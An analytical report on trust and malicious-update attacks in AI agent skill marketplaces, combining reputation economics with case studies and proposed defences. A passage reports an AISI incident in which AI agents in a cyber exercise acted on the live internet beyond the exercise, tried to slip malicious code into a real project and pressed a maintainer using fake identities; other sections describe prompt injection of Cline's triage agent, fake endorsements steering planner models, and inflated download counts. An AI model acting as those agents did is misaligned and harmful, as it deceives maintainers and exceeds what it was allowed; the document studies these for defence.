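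An earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the size of this premium. Suppose that a good product sells at price p and costs c to make, while the worst product the law allows costs c₀. A seller can keep making the good product and earn p − c in every period. Alternatively, the seller can pass off the worst product at the full price, earn p − c₀ once, and leave the market. Shapiro calls this a "fly-by-night" strategy. With an interest rate of r per period, honesty is at least as profitable if

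(1 + r) ÷ r × (p − c) ≥ p − c₀

The left-hand side is the same as V, with p − c as the income and d equal to 1 ÷ (1 + r). Solving for the price gives

p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

The premium, which is the last term, grows with the amount a seller can save by cheating and with the time buyers take to notice. If they take n periods, the premium becomes ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) × (c − c₀). For a product that costs $10 to make well and $4 to make badly, at an illustrative interest rate of 2% a month, a premium of 12 cents is enough if buyers notice within a month, but it has to be $1.61 if they take a year.

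Skills are a harder case than Shapiro's products in both respects. A free skill can't carry a price premium, and theft that leaves the skill working may go unnoticed for a long time. The possible gain from cheating is also larger. In Shapiro's basic model, a cheating seller saves some production costs on one item per period. But a malicious update can reach everyone who has installed the skill, and sending it to 50,000 machines costs about as much as sending it to one.

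Shapiro also found that raising the minimum legal quality reduces the necessary premium, because it limits how much a seller can gain by cheating. Limiting what an installed skill can access would similarly reduce v.

### Selling a good name or replacing a bad one

So far the calculation has assumed that the person who built the reputation still controls it. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which a firm's only asset is its name, which summarises its reputation, and customers can't see when the firm changes hands. In this model, an active market for names always develops, and that market has no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names.

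The attack threshold suggests why a skill's reputation might attract the wrong buyer. Suppose the publisher who earns $500 a month has a skill that has reached 100,000 machines. Another honest publisher with the same prospects would pay at most $25,000 for the account, but an attacker expecting $0.50 from each machine could pay up to $50,000. At any price between the two, the seller does better selling to the attacker than keeping the skill, and may never learn why the buyer wants it.

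The possibility of a sale may also weaken the rewards for running a skill well. In *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, Marvel and Ye (2008) found that when owners can sell their trademarks, they receive the full value of a good reputation at the sale but earn smaller premiums while still in business.

Someone who misbehaves can escape a bad reputation by adopting a new identity. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied communities where this is easy. Their model still allows a good deal of cooperation, as long as newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members, which discourages people from starting again. They proved that, in a large population where people meet at random and occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation.

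Shapiro's model also requires new sellers to begin at the price of the lowest-quality product, whatever quality they supply. If they could charge more from the start, cheats could enter the market, sell one bad product at a profit and leave.

These findings imply that newcomers to a skill marketplace should face a real burden before users trust them. Honest newcomers would bear it too, which is the "social cost" in Friedman and Resnick's title. A waiting period is a weak burden because an attacker can let dozens of accounts age at once. Low early install counts are also a poor barrier if automated accounts can inflate them. The cost of starting again has to be compared with q·v·N, and it may be close to zero for a free account with a copied skill.

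### What eBay sellers did before they left

Online auctions offer some evidence on how sellers respond to these incentives. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) uses the feedback histories of a panel of eBay sellers. Sellers' sales grew by 5% a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards, a rate that would halve sales in a little over eight weeks. Buyers evidently paid attention to reputation, so a seller who wanted to stay in business had good reason to protect it.

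The later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, an earlier version of the work by Cabral and Hortacsu, explained this with a model in which the first negative rating lowers a seller's reputation and the seller then puts in less effort because there is less reputation to protect.

Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. This could be because some sellers decided to quit and then stopped delivering what they had promised, or because honest sellers ran into trouble, collected complaints and gave up. The feedback pattern is consistent with deliberate cashing in but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show whether the decision to quit or the complaints came first.

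The earlier version also predicted that sellers with bad records might return under a new identity, and that better sellers had more to gain from earning good feedback as buyers before they sold anything. Cabral and Hortacsu describe their evidence as broadly consistent with the model, and conclude that buyers and sellers responded strategically to eBay's reputation system.

An eBay seller who begins to cheat usually does so one parcel at a time. Buyers notice when an item is missing or broken, and their complaints can warn the next customer. A skill's first malicious version may reach most of its existing users before any of them complains. The eBay findings support the claim that people behave worse when they have less future business to protect, but bad ratings probably protect skill users less than they protect eBay buyers.

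### When reputation does deter an attack

Reputation still restrains publishers who would lose valuable future business. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, calls it an important force that keeps quality from deteriorating, but an imperfect one because it rewards good work only after a delay. A company that gives away a skill to promote a paid product would also risk its income from that product. In the table's example of a company earning $1 million a month from business that depends on trust, an attack would need to reach more than 100 million machines to pay off.

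Deterrence also works better if the publisher's income grows with the number of users. Suppose each machine brings in m dollars a month, so that h = m·N. The condition for a profitable attack becomes

q·v·N > m·N ÷ (1 − d)

N cancels out, leaving q·v > m ÷ (1 − d). With q·v at $0.50 and d at 0.98, honesty is the better choice if the publisher earns more than one cent per machine per month, however popular the skill becomes. If q·v were $5, the publisher would need more than ten cents. A subscription can therefore restrain a publisher in a way that a fixed salary or a one-off payment can't, because subscription income grows with the number of machines, as the proceeds of an attack do.

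The publisher must also expect to remain in business. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, notes that reputation stops motivating people as they approach retirement, and asks whether the chance to sell a firm's name can restore the incentive. A good sale price would give an owner a reason to protect the name until the sale, but the buyer also needs a reason to protect it afterward.

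Finally, users must be able to trace an attack to the publisher quickly enough for the loss of business to matter. If the publisher can blame an intruder or reopen under another name, it keeps much of V, so the threshold falls. Bonds or identity checks could raise it again, if marketplaces were willing to require them.

A well-known company with a long record and a large paying business may satisfy all of these conditions. If it does, its record is reasonable evidence that the company itself won't attack its users. The record is much weaker evidence that the next update is safe, because an intruder who takes over the company's account would collect q·v·N and lose none of V.

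## What changes when the publisher is an AI agent

A marketplace account looks the same whether a person or an AI agent runs it. An agent can write a skill, answer complaints, fix faults and publish new versions, usually for the person or company that set it up. If an agent-run account releases a malicious update, an attacker may have been using the agent all along, someone may have manipulated an honest publisher's agent, or the agent may have pursued a harmful goal that nobody gave it. Attackers have promoted skills through an agent persona, and someone has exploited an honest developer's agent to reach the developer's releases. There is less evidence of agents misbehaving without an attacker, and it comes from a test.

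Agents already do much of the routine work on skills. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, examined 6,957 commits (saved changes) that revised 3,159 skills. They found the signature of an AI agent or bot on 37.6% of them, compared with 40.5% of other commits in the same repositories. The signatures come from commit metadata, so they show that a tool took part but not who decided to publish the change or whether anyone read it. The count misses agents that leave no signature. An agent's signature is too common to serve as a warning. Frequent updates are also normal, with a median gap between versions of under three days.

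### Attackers who run accounts through agents

In February 2026, Somalkar and Regalado of the security firm Straiker described a cryptocurrency scam whose promoter posed as an AI agent (*Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*). The persona, BobVonNeumann, recommended a ClawHub skill to other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, without revealing that its own operator had published the skill. The skill contained instructions to store the private keys to users' cryptocurrency wallets unprotected, buy a worthless token and route payments through the operator's servers. The same ClawHub account also offered an image-generation skill, which Somalkar and Regalado think was there to make the account look credible.

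Straiker concludes that a human was behind the persona, because someone had to open the accounts, rent the servers and fund the wallets. That is reasonable evidence of human control, but it doesn't show how much of the posting an agent did. The case also wasn't a rug pull in the strict sense, because Straiker doesn't report any period when the scam skill was harmless. The skill drew some of its credibility from a different skill rather than from its own earlier versions.

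Straiker, which sells AI security services, says attackers already use this method widely, but it documents only one campaign in detail. It doesn't say how many agents followed the recommendation, and it puts the token's total market value at about $2,400. The case is good evidence that scammers have begun advertising to agents, but it does little to show that the advertising works.

An AI agent can build a track record quickly. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that an agent using the account name Kai Gritun opened more than 100 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in two weeks. Maintainers of well-known projects, including Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, accepted some of them without being told that an AI had written them. The agent then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work and cited the accepted changes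 as proof of its competence. The security firm Socket called this "reputation farming". According to a news report on longform.social, Socket also said that the activity was not malicious and had passed human review. Nobody has shown that the account's operator planned an attack, but an attacker could build a track record the same way.

Cheaper maintenance changes which attacks are worth attempting. Suppose that maintaining a skill for a year costs $5,200 in a person's time or $260 in an agent's running costs, and that an attacker maintains 20 skills, each with a 5% chance of reaching 50,000 machines. On average, one skill will reach that many, and if the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. At $0.50 a machine, as in the earlier example, the average proceeds are $25,000. The attacker would lose money if people maintained all 20 skills for $104,000, but would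 make a profit if agents did it for $5,200. These figures are invented, but they show how an attacker using agents could maintain many accounts while waiting for one to become popular, and abandon those that never did.

Agents also make it easier for an attacker to start again under a new name after an attack. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that one operator may run several agents and use them to manipulate ratings, and that software can automate creating and coordinating these identities. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often this happens.

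An AI agent lets an attacker prepare rug pulls with less work and on a larger scale, though easier maintenance also helps honest publishers. Accounts run by one system may also share patterns of behavior that reveal that they are connected.

### Honest agents that someone manipulates

An agent that maintains software has to read text from strangers, such as bug reports. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes such text so that the agent will treat it as instructions. If the agent has permission to publish and follows instructions to release a malicious update, the update comes from the real publisher's account, which has a genuine good record. A stronger password would not help because the attacker doesn't have to break into the account.

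The closest documented case involves Cline, a popular coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an AI agent to sort incoming reports on GitHub and gave it broad privileges. Khan explains in *Clinejection* that until 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have exploited that agent to compromise Cline's releases. Khan had found the flaw and prepared a demonstration. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that an attacker discovered the demonstration before Khan announced it and used the same flaw to steal publishing secrets.

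On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token, which works like a password, to release a new version of Cline's command-line program. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the only change was an added step that installed the legitimate OpenClaw agent. Cline's team replaced the release about eight hours later, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. The Hacker News quotes a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs who considered the overall impact low, and notes that the attacker's identity and purpose were unclear.

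This is strong evidence that a message to an AI agent can lead to an unauthorised release under a trusted name. However, the manipulated agent sorted reports and did not publish the release, and Cline's program is an ordinary software package, not a skill. No public report appears to describe the full sequence on a skill marketplace, in which an honest publisher's agent accepts a malicious instruction, puts it into a skill and releases the new version.

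An agent's long, clean record offers little protection against a well-written malicious message, because the agent may never have seen one before. Publishers that use the same model in similar ways may also share a weakness, so one message could work against many accounts, even if each has a clean record.

### Agents that act on a harmful goal of their own

To carry out a rug pull on its own initiative, an AI agent would have to form a harmful goal, behave well long enough to gain users, and then send them a malicious update. As far as public reports show, no agent has done this on a skill marketplace.

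The nearest evidence is the August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

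AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood its actions were real.

The agent used harmful means to complete the exercise it had been given, and the report doesn't show that it had formed a harmful goal of its own. The activity shows that an agent can deceive code reviewers without anyone telling it to, but it lasted only from 25 to 28 July, so it isn't an example of an agent doing months of honest work to prepare for an attack.

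Later agents in the exercise found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so an account's past activity did not always come from the agent now using it.

### The model changes but the reputation stays

A reputation belongs to an account name, but the account's behaviour depends on the model, the instructions and memory loaded into it, and the person or company operating it. The operator can switch to a cheaper model or rewrite the instructions overnight, and the model's provider can update it without involving the operator. The skill format doesn't require publishers to disclose any of these changes.

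Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested what happens when only an agent's model changes. They switched between three models with publicly available weights while keeping the operator-supplied persona, memory and standing rules fixed, along with the task and how the operator presented it. Each model first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then made workplace decisions in 12 regulated fields and faced a challenge to each answer. The full experiment had 5,760 runs.

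With the same persona and memory, Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of decisions after the challenge, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Gemma's differences from the other two were statistically significant, but the difference between DeepSeek and GLM was not. An operator who replaced Gemma with GLM would see violations rise from about three per hundred decisions to about six. Asking the models about their intentions would not have revealed this difference, because all three expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run.

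The supplied persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the other two models. Adding a note that the agent's identity and values had survived an update made no measurable difference to any of the three. These effects are small and come from multiple-choice decisions on one benchmark, which did not test publishing or malicious intent. They support checking each replacement model, but not assuming that every new model will behave worse.

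Some behaviour may carry over if the new model continues from its predecessor's work. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a small model gained about 35 percentage points in performance when it continued from a larger model's session history instead of handling every session itself. It also showed more of the larger model's habits, but the experiment didn't establish that they caused the gain. A publisher who keeps the agent's full history may preserve more of its behaviour than one who reloads only a short persona.

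When an AI agent has published fifty clean versions of a skill, that record is evidence about the configuration that produced them. If that configuration is replaced, the record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that it shares whatever kept those versions clean.

| What changes | What the old record may still show | What users can no longer infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The operator's past honesty and care | How the new model responds to pressure or manipulation |
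| The instructions or memory | What the model is capable of | What the agent is now trying to do |
| The operator | How the existing skill has worked so far | Whether the person in control is honest |

A change of operator resembles the sale of a trusted publisher's reputation, described in the previous section. But an operator can replace the agent's model or instructions without a sale, so even a marketplace that tracked every change of ownership would miss these changes.

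### What ERC-8004 attaches a score to

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a way for agents to carry public reputations from one service to another using Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain together). *AgentValve* (2026) still describes this as a proposed standard, although the scheme's contracts have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. ERC-8004 covers agents that offer services and was not designed specifically for skill marketplaces.

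The scheme has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, and the Reputation Registry records customers' feedback against that number. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

A score therefore belongs to the token's number, not to a particular model, prompt or operator. Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard lets the owner transfer the token or update the file that describes the agent. According to its text, the scheme can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities are non-malicious. ERC-8004 provides only what Gatta and colleagues call protocol identity, the persistent number, and not economic identity, the person or organisation that can be held to account.

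In the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't include its underlying model. The reply was that services needing a particular model could have validators rerun the work or provide technical proof of what ran, while others could rely on reputation. Those validator checks depend on the Validation Registry. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) could not find that registry in use on any of the main networks they studied up to 13 May 2026.

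Xiong and colleagues also searched the feedback on Ethereum and two other blockchains for Sybil reviewers, meaning groups of accounts that appear to act together under common control.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Reviewers flagged as Sybil | Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing flagged reviewers | Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
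| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 50,985 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

The registry prevents an agent's owner from rating it directly, but it can't stop the owner from using other accounts that seem unrelated. According to *AgentValve*, more than 98% of the feedback records include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. On each blockchain, one new review with the maximum score was enough to raise the median rated agent's score above 90, a threshold buyers might use to decide which agents to trust.

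## The view that reputation can be repaired

People will keep relying on some kind of trust score whatever security researchers advise, so one response to fake scores is to build better ones. Few users could check the skills they install, and reading the files may not be enough. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*, the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly argues that a skill file can look innocent because the danger lies in how the agent interprets it. He also says that people stop reading permission prompts by about the tenth one and just click "Allow".

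Marketplaces expect users to consult reputation signals. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* tells ClawHub users to check a skill's owner, source, permissions and scan status before installing it, along with any stars, downloads and install counts shown. If users will look at these numbers anyway, a marketplace can make them harder to fake and make publishers lose more when they abuse a good reputation.

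The second aim fits the earlier attack threshold of 50,000 machines for a publisher whose honest business is worth $25,000. Anything else the publisher would lose by attacking raises that threshold.

### What publishers must show today

ClawHub's rules are stricter than they were in early 2026, but they mostly cover names and files. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub checks that the publisher's access token allows publishing under the chosen owner name. It then keeps the release out of search and blocks installation until those exact files pass automated security checks. The July 2026 version of *Publishing* said only that new releases "may" be held back until review finished.

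The current rules require neither a legal identity nor a deposit, and they don't specify a minimum account age. However, The Hacker News reported a one-week minimum in early 2026, and *Clawhub Publish Howto*, a user-written guide, lists an error message for accounts less than 14 days old.

ClawHub protects some names. The first part of a scoped plugin name must match its owner, and anyone who believes another account has taken their project's name can ask staff to step in. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists useful evidence, such as a GitHub organisation's history, control of a web domain or a trademark. Staff can transfer, rename or hide the listing, but only after somebody notices the impostor and files a claim.

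Anthropic requires more of developers in its own directory. Its Software Directory Policy (Anthropic, 2026), published in April, covers skill folders as well as MCP servers and requires developers to provide verified contact information and a support channel. It also bans skills that direct Claude to fetch further behavioural instructions from outside sources, which would rule out many live references.

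GitHub has a command for publishing skills from a code repository. Its Arch Linux manual page, *gh skill publish*, lists only checks on naming and format. In July 2026, skills.sh listed the Paperclip impostor's skills when the GitHub organisation behind them was three days old, so its checks at the time did not exclude a new publisher using someone else's name.

Li and colleagues say that the major community marketplaces impose no mandatory security review, but this is no longer quite true of ClawHub, which requires automated checks. A publisher can still pass every check without anyone learning the publisher's identity.

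### Verified identity behind accounts

Verification can mean checking that a publisher controls a website or owns the project whose name they use, or that a particular person or company is responsible for the account.

A website check takes the least effort of these, but the Paperclip impostor would have passed it by registering a look-alike domain. To catch the impostor, someone at the marketplace would have had to compare the listing with the genuine Paperclip project.

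Checking legal identity takes more work. The publisher sends the marketplace a passport or company registration, the marketplace matches it to the account, and users see a name or a mark. If the publisher attacks, the marketplace can ban the person as well as the account and pass the details to the police. Suppose the publisher sees a 10% chance of a punishment they would pay $100,000 to avoid. That adds $10,000 to the expected cost of an attack and raises the threshold from 50,000 to 70,000 machines. The check also makes it harder to start again under a new name, since each new account needs another real, borrowed or stolen identity.

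The check covers only accounts on the marketplace that runs it. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious ClawHub skill that sent Windows users to a file on GitHub, hosted by an account created specifically for the campaign. Even if ClawHub had verified the skill's publisher, it would have had no control over the GitHub account.

Identity checks would also burden honest publishers. Some developers use pseudonyms because of an employer, a hostile government or a wish for privacy, and a marketplace that stores their identity documents becomes a target for thieves. The marketplace could keep identities private and show users only that it had checked them, but publishers would still have to trust it with the records. Newcomers without the required documents might be unable to publish, and a criminal could evade the check by paying someone else to register.

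A verified account is also worth more to an intruder, who would take over the verification mark along with the rest of the developer's reputation.

### Install counts that resist inflation

O'Reilly demonstrated on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub, how easily a download count could be faked. PromptRiskDB, a site with entries from the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the demonstration to 26 January 2026. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, and wrote a script that repeatedly requested the download. He told The Stack that the marketplace did not limit the rate of requests or check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly.

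The count passed 4,000 and the skill reached the top of the download chart. Developers in seven countries then downloaded it before he ended the experiment. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill only displayed a message telling users they had been harmlessly hacked.

O'Reilly's own account is good evidence that the counter was open to anyone, but weaker evidence of how strongly the ranking influenced people, because he had no skill with a genuine count for comparison. A later snapshot in SecureClaw's *What would Elon do* shows 4,501 downloads, 11 stars and 3 installs. A gap that large should have attracted attention, although O'Reilly had disarmed the skill by then, and the snapshot doesn't explain how the installs were counted.

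A marketplace could repair its download counter in stages. It would first limit how quickly one source can request downloads, then count each signed-in account or machine only once. Next, it would give less weight to accounts that are new or that act in concert. Finally, it could replace total downloads with the number of copies still in use, so that a burst of downloads in January would not inflate a listing's count in June.

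Under OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, ClawHub already prohibits raising installs, downloads or stars through automation, self-install loops, fake accounts or paid engagement. Penalties range from hiding a listing to banning the publisher. ClawHub may use statistical signals to find offenders, but it treats a signal as a reason to look closer, because an unusual pattern can have an innocent cause.

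Counting installs more carefully makes them more expensive to fake, but not impossible. If each counted install needed a separate account that cost $1 to create, 4,000 fake installs would cost about $4,000. That would stop a prankster, but not an attacker who expects to collect $25,000. The extra checks also require the marketplace to collect more information about who installs what.

Even an accurate count would measure only popularity. In an undated scan of ClawHub's 50 most downloaded skills, Rotifer found that the top skill, with 311,000 downloads, and the third had disappeared from the marketplace's download interface. Both carried a "Suspicious" flag despite their popularity, though a flag doesn't prove that a skill is malicious.

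### Endorsements written by the attacker

Fake reputation can also mislead agents. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested this with SkillSec-Eval, a framework built around 327 real skills in 15 groups. The skills in each group did similar jobs, so a malicious one had to compete with plausible alternatives. For each request, a planner (the model that chooses which skill to use) was given the descriptions and declared permissions of five candidates, but not the instructions they would run.

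In one attack, Badhe and Tiwari added fake signs of reputation, such as the words "Official Skill", to the malicious candidate's description. The planner then chose that candidate in 45.64% of queries. They also tested four other ways of manipulating the planner's input, and repeated each test after a filter had cleaned the candidates' metadata.

| What the attacker did | Malicious skill chosen | After cleaning |
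|---|---|---|
| Added false endorsements | 45.64% | 8.72% |
| Falsely claimed that the skill worked only on the user's machine | 27.27% | 0.00% |
| Hid sensitive permission requests | 11.36% | 5.68% |
| Used an ordinary-looking description | 9.88% | 2.47% |
| Wrote instructions aimed at the planner | 4.69% | 3.65% |

False endorsements worked almost ten times as often as openly telling the planner what to do. The fourth row gives a rough baseline for how often a malicious skill would win without any special claims. Compared with that baseline, cleaning removed nearly all of the endorsements' advantage.

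For this test, the paper's description of the set-up names Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its results section names the much older Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the planner was the older model, the 45.64% figure may be a poor guide to current agents. The result still supports keeping reputation claims out of text that publishers write. A marketplace could remove all such claims from descriptions and supply its own evidence in a separate field.

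ClawHub has taken a step in this direction by rejecting words such as "official", "verified" and "trusted" as topic labels, which appear as filters on its browsing page. The published rule covers labels, so it might not catch the same words in a description. ClawHub also cannot control how other sites present its skills. ClawKit's *What Would Elon Do?*, a page in a third-party directory, displays O'Reilly's disarmed skill under the heading "Official Verified", directly above his warning not to trust popularity metrics.

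### A separate record for each version

A publisher's record normally carries over to every new release. A marketplace could instead attach the record to one exact version, identified by a hash (a short code computed from its files), and to its declared permissions. Version 50 might then show 50,000 installs and six months without a confirmed complaint, while version 51 would start at zero. If version 51 also added network access to its permissions, the marketplace would ask users to approve the change.

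A week of use can reveal something about version 51 itself, which the publisher's history can't. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the version is malicious, and that users would report a malicious version within a week 60% of the time. A week without reports lowers the chance to about 0.4%. If nobody would notice the theft within the week, as with the Paperclip skills, the chance stays at 1%.

dylanzhangzx (2026), a contributor to ClawHub's code, has drafted something similar for plugins in *feat*. A user or program would ask about a particular version and receive its file hashes, source, scan results and review status in one reply. A passing result would mean that the version had a clean, up-to-date scan and that ClawHub had not blocked it, but not that anyone had endorsed the plugin.

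ClawHub lets plugin publishers name the GitHub repository and workflow allowed to release a package. An automated review found that the draft displayed the current setting even for older versions, which could suggest that an old release had a safeguard its publisher added later. dylanzhangzx agreed to separate current information about the package from evidence about the chosen version.

Tying a record to permissions is harder because the skill specification doesn't require hosts to enforce the permissions a skill declares, as Li and colleagues found. An attacker could leave the permission list alone and change only the instructions. Enforcement is possible, since ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, confined each plugin to the operations in its manifest. But that approach suited fixed calls to a remote service better than free-form instructions on a user's own computer.

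Version records also take time to build up. New versions often come out within days of each other, so many would be replaced before anyone had learned much about them. A version record also wouldn't cover changes to the content that a live reference points to.

### A reset when control changes

Resetting a skill's reputation when its publisher transfers it would stop the buyer from acquiring that reputation along with the name. The marketplace would clear the skill's publisher record, announce the new owner and suspend automatic updates until each user agreed to continue. Suspending updates matters most, because clearing the record doesn't protect people who already have the skill.

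In the earlier example, a skill on 100,000 machines is worth $25,000 to its honest owner and up to $50,000 to an attacker. If only a fifth of users accept the new owner, the attacker can expect $10,000 and will offer no more than that, so the owner would do better to keep the skill.

An honest buyer would lose users as well. If income fell in proportion, the skill would be worth only $5,000 to that buyer, and a tired maintainer might abandon it instead of handing it to someone who would look after it. The maintainer could also sell the password privately. No transfer would then appear on the marketplace, so the reset would never happen and the attacker could still pay $50,000.

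ClawHub can detect transfers made through its own system. A transfer to another user normally requires the recipient to accept, but the publishing rules contain nothing about asking the skill's users or resetting its record. OpenClaw also lets someone with sufficient rights over both accounts move a skill to a new owner while publishing a new version. This is convenient for developers moving personal projects to company accounts, but a skill's owner and content can then change at the same time.

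### A deposit that the publisher can lose

With a deposit, the publisher puts money at risk before gaining an audience. The marketplace holds it while the skill is available and for some months after the last update. An honest publisher who leaves gets it back, while one who ships a malicious update forfeits it. The condition for a profitable attack becomes

q·v·N > V + D

where D is the deposit and, as before, q·v·N is what the attack brings in and V is the value of staying honest. With V at $25,000 and D at $10,000, the attack has to bring in more than $35,000. At $0.50 a machine, the threshold rises from 50,000 to 70,000 machines. The table applies the same calculation to three of the publishers from the earlier example.

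| Publisher | No deposit | $10,000 deposit | $100,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest steady business | 50,000 machines | 70,000 | 250,000 |
| Same business, likely to close soon | 5,000 machines | 25,000 | 205,000 |
| Free skill with no benefit to its publisher | Any number | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The deposit makes the most difference for free skills, whose publishers otherwise have no income to lose. The figures assume that the marketplace always catches the attacker and always returns an honest publisher's money. If an attacker has a 50% chance of keeping the deposit, $10,000 deters only as much as $5,000 would, and the first publisher's threshold falls to 60,000 machines. If honest publishers never get the deposit back, it deters nobody, because publishers lose it whether or not they attack.

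Deposits are especially burdensome for an attacker who runs many accounts. In the earlier example, AI agents maintained 20 skills for $5,200 a year, and on average one grew large enough to yield $25,000. Deposits of $10,000 per skill would tie up $200,000. At 5% interest, that costs $10,000 a year, and the attacker would also forfeit one $10,000 deposit after the attack. The total cost would be $25,200, slightly more than the attack yields.

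An honest developer would face the same charge on a smaller scale. At 5% interest, a $10,000 deposit would cost a developer who had the money to spare $500 a year. OpenClaw says that ClawHub doesn't support paid skills, so the developer could not recover the cost by charging for the skill there. Students and hobbyists would be the first to leave. A deposit that grew with the number of installs would be smaller for newcomers, but a developer whose free skill became unexpectedly popular would have to put up a large sum.

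Well-funded attackers can treat the deposit as an expense. If one machine holds cloud credentials worth $50,000, an attacker with no honest business to protect would forfeit a $10,000 deposit to steal them. A government spying on a particular company might pay much more.

Someone also has to decide who forfeits a deposit. If an intruder hijacks an account and publishes malware, taking the owner's deposit punishes a victim, although the threat of losing it would encourage owners to protect their accounts. But if the marketplace excuses anyone who claims to have been hijacked, attackers will make that claim too.

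### The patient publisher with a real record

A hypothetical publisher has used their legal name for two years and earns $500 a month from a skill installed on 100,000 machines. Every install is genuine, every past version deserved its good record, the skill has never changed hands, and the marketplace holds a $10,000 deposit. If the publisher expects to lose the deposit and sees a 10% chance of the $100,000 punishment, an attack would cost them $45,000 in all and bring in $50,000.

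The repaired signals would all be true, so better verification would expose nothing. The publisher may have decided on the attack only in the third year, because of debt, a threat or a grievance.

Larger deposits and a greater chance of punishment could make this attack unprofitable, but they would do little to stop someone acting under threat or out of anger. A record tied to version 51 could warn people who waited to install it, but only if some earlier users noticed the theft and reported it.

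## The view that every update should be reviewed as new

A marketplace could review every update before anyone receives it, as carefully as it would review a stranger's first submission. That review could reveal that version 51 steals passwords before any user installs it. On this view, approval covers only the exact content a reviewer examined, so any change requires a new review. A publisher with two honest years and 100,000 genuine installs would be reviewed as strictly as a newcomer.

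Reviewing every update as new can catch a rug pull because the malicious version, unlike the harmless ones before it, usually contains something a reviewer could find. It works only if reviewers can recognise malicious changes without blocking too many honest ones, and if agents later use the same content the reviewers examined.

### Why approval should lapse

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that a skill is untrusted code until someone has verified it. A digital signature shows who endorsed a skill's files and whether anyone has altered them since, but not whether the skill behaves as described. A malicious update from the real publisher can therefore carry a valid signature.

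Metere would give every skill one of four verification levels. At the lowest, nobody has checked the skill, and the user must approve every action that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email. At the second, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within a declared list of capabilities. A skill reaches the third by also passing adversarial tests. The fourth requires a formal proof of the skill's behaviour, which Metere calls aspirational. The agent's software asks the user for approval less often as the level rises, which matters because people soon stop reading permission prompts.

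If an agent edits a skill that it has loaded, Metere treats the result as a new skill that needs verification before the next session. A publisher's update also changes the content, so the same reasoning would return the updated skill to the lowest level. Metere's company, Enclawed, has an interest in the idea because the scheme draws on its software. The paper only sketches how to evaluate the scheme.

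### How a reviewer would check an update

A reviewer can use the last approved version to decide where to start. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes comparing the hash of each component with the hash from a verified version. The reviewer begins with the components that differ, then checks how they interact with the unchanged ones, because an edited instruction can make an old script do something new. The comparison has to be exact, because a reviewer who skips anything that closely resembles the old version can miss a small but crucial edit. In one set of test attacks, that edit was a single line telling the agent to run the payload.

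In the Paperclip campaign, an exact comparison of the skill folders would have exposed the 11 July change, but not the server code the impostor had added five days earlier.

The reviewer would next check whether the update came from the usual account, whether control of that account had changed, and whether the update added or replaced any outside software packages. These checks could expose some hijacked accounts and compromised dependencies, but a publisher carrying out their own rug pull would pass the account checks.

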